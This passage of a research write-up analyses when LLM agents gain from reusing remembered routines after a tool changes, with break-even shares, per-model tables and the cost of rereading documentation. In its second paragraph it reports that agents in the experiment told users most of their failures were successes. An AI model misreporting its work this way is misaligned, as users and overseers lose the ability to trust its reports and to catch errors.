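With incomplete documentation, agents succeeded 100 percent of the time with valid experience, 63 percent with no experience and 23 percent with outdated experience. The break-even share is therefore 37/77, or about 48 percent. With complete documentation that gave the names of fields and values, agents without experience already succeeded every time, so reuse could not improve success. When the documentation was the only source for the meaning of a number, the break-even share was about 21 percent. That figure averages two tests with very different results, about 42 percent for the numbering of weekdays, which agents without experience often got wrong, and about 5 percent for the direction of a priority scale, which they nearly always looked up.

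These are shares of tasks, not of changes. If a tool changes once in every 100 tasks and the agent keeps using the old version for 20 tasks after each change, its experience is outdated for 20 percent of tasks. With incomplete documentation, reuse would still be worthwhile at that rate. If the agent never notices the change, its experience is outdated for nearly all later tasks. Agents in the experiment reported most of their failures to the user as successes, so they could plausibly go a long time without adapting to a change.

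The break-even share also depends on how well the agent manages without a routine. With incomplete documentation, the results for individual models were:

| Model | Success without experience | Share of outdated tasks below which reuse pays |
|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 43% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49% | 51% |
| Inkling | 50% | 50% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 52% | 47% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 85% | 25% |
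| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | Reuse never raises success |

Qwen3.8-Flash had the least to gain from experience because it checked its results whether or not it had done the task before. For the weaker models, a routine made up for poor checking, so it was worth keeping even if it was wrong almost half the time.

Counting effort as well as success strengthens the case for reuse. With incomplete documentation, agents averaged 5.1 model calls without experience, 3.1 with valid experience and 4.8 with outdated experience. If a successful task is worth 10 calls, the break-even share rises from 48 to about 61 percent. If it is worth 100 calls, the share is about 50 percent, because the saved calls hardly matter. Neither figure includes the harm a failure may do when the user believes the task succeeded.

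Starting afresh is often not sensible. In the review-panel tests, agents without the earlier experience succeeded in at most 10 percent of cases, far less often than agents with outdated experience. Those with outdated experience almost always remembered the right people or other details and went wrong only in how they entered them. An agent in that position should keep what it remembers about the task but check whether the tool still works the same way.

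Xu and colleagues measured the extra work one such check takes. When they added an instruction to read complete documentation next to the request, agents whose experience was still valid made 3.55 calls per task instead of 2.92 and processed 40 percent more input text, while their success rate stayed at 100 percent. For agents with outdated experience, the same instruction raised success from 46 to 99 percent and slightly reduced the number of calls. If a success is worth 100 calls, reading the documentation every time is worthwhile once experience is outdated for more than about 1.2 percent of tasks. If a success is worth only 10 calls, the threshold is about 10 percent.

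When documentation is incomplete, agents have to check the saved result instead. Xu and colleagues tested the instruction to do this only on agents with outdated experience, which used many of their extra calls to correct mistakes. No one has measured how much extra work the check would add for an agent whose routine still worked, as it would on most days.
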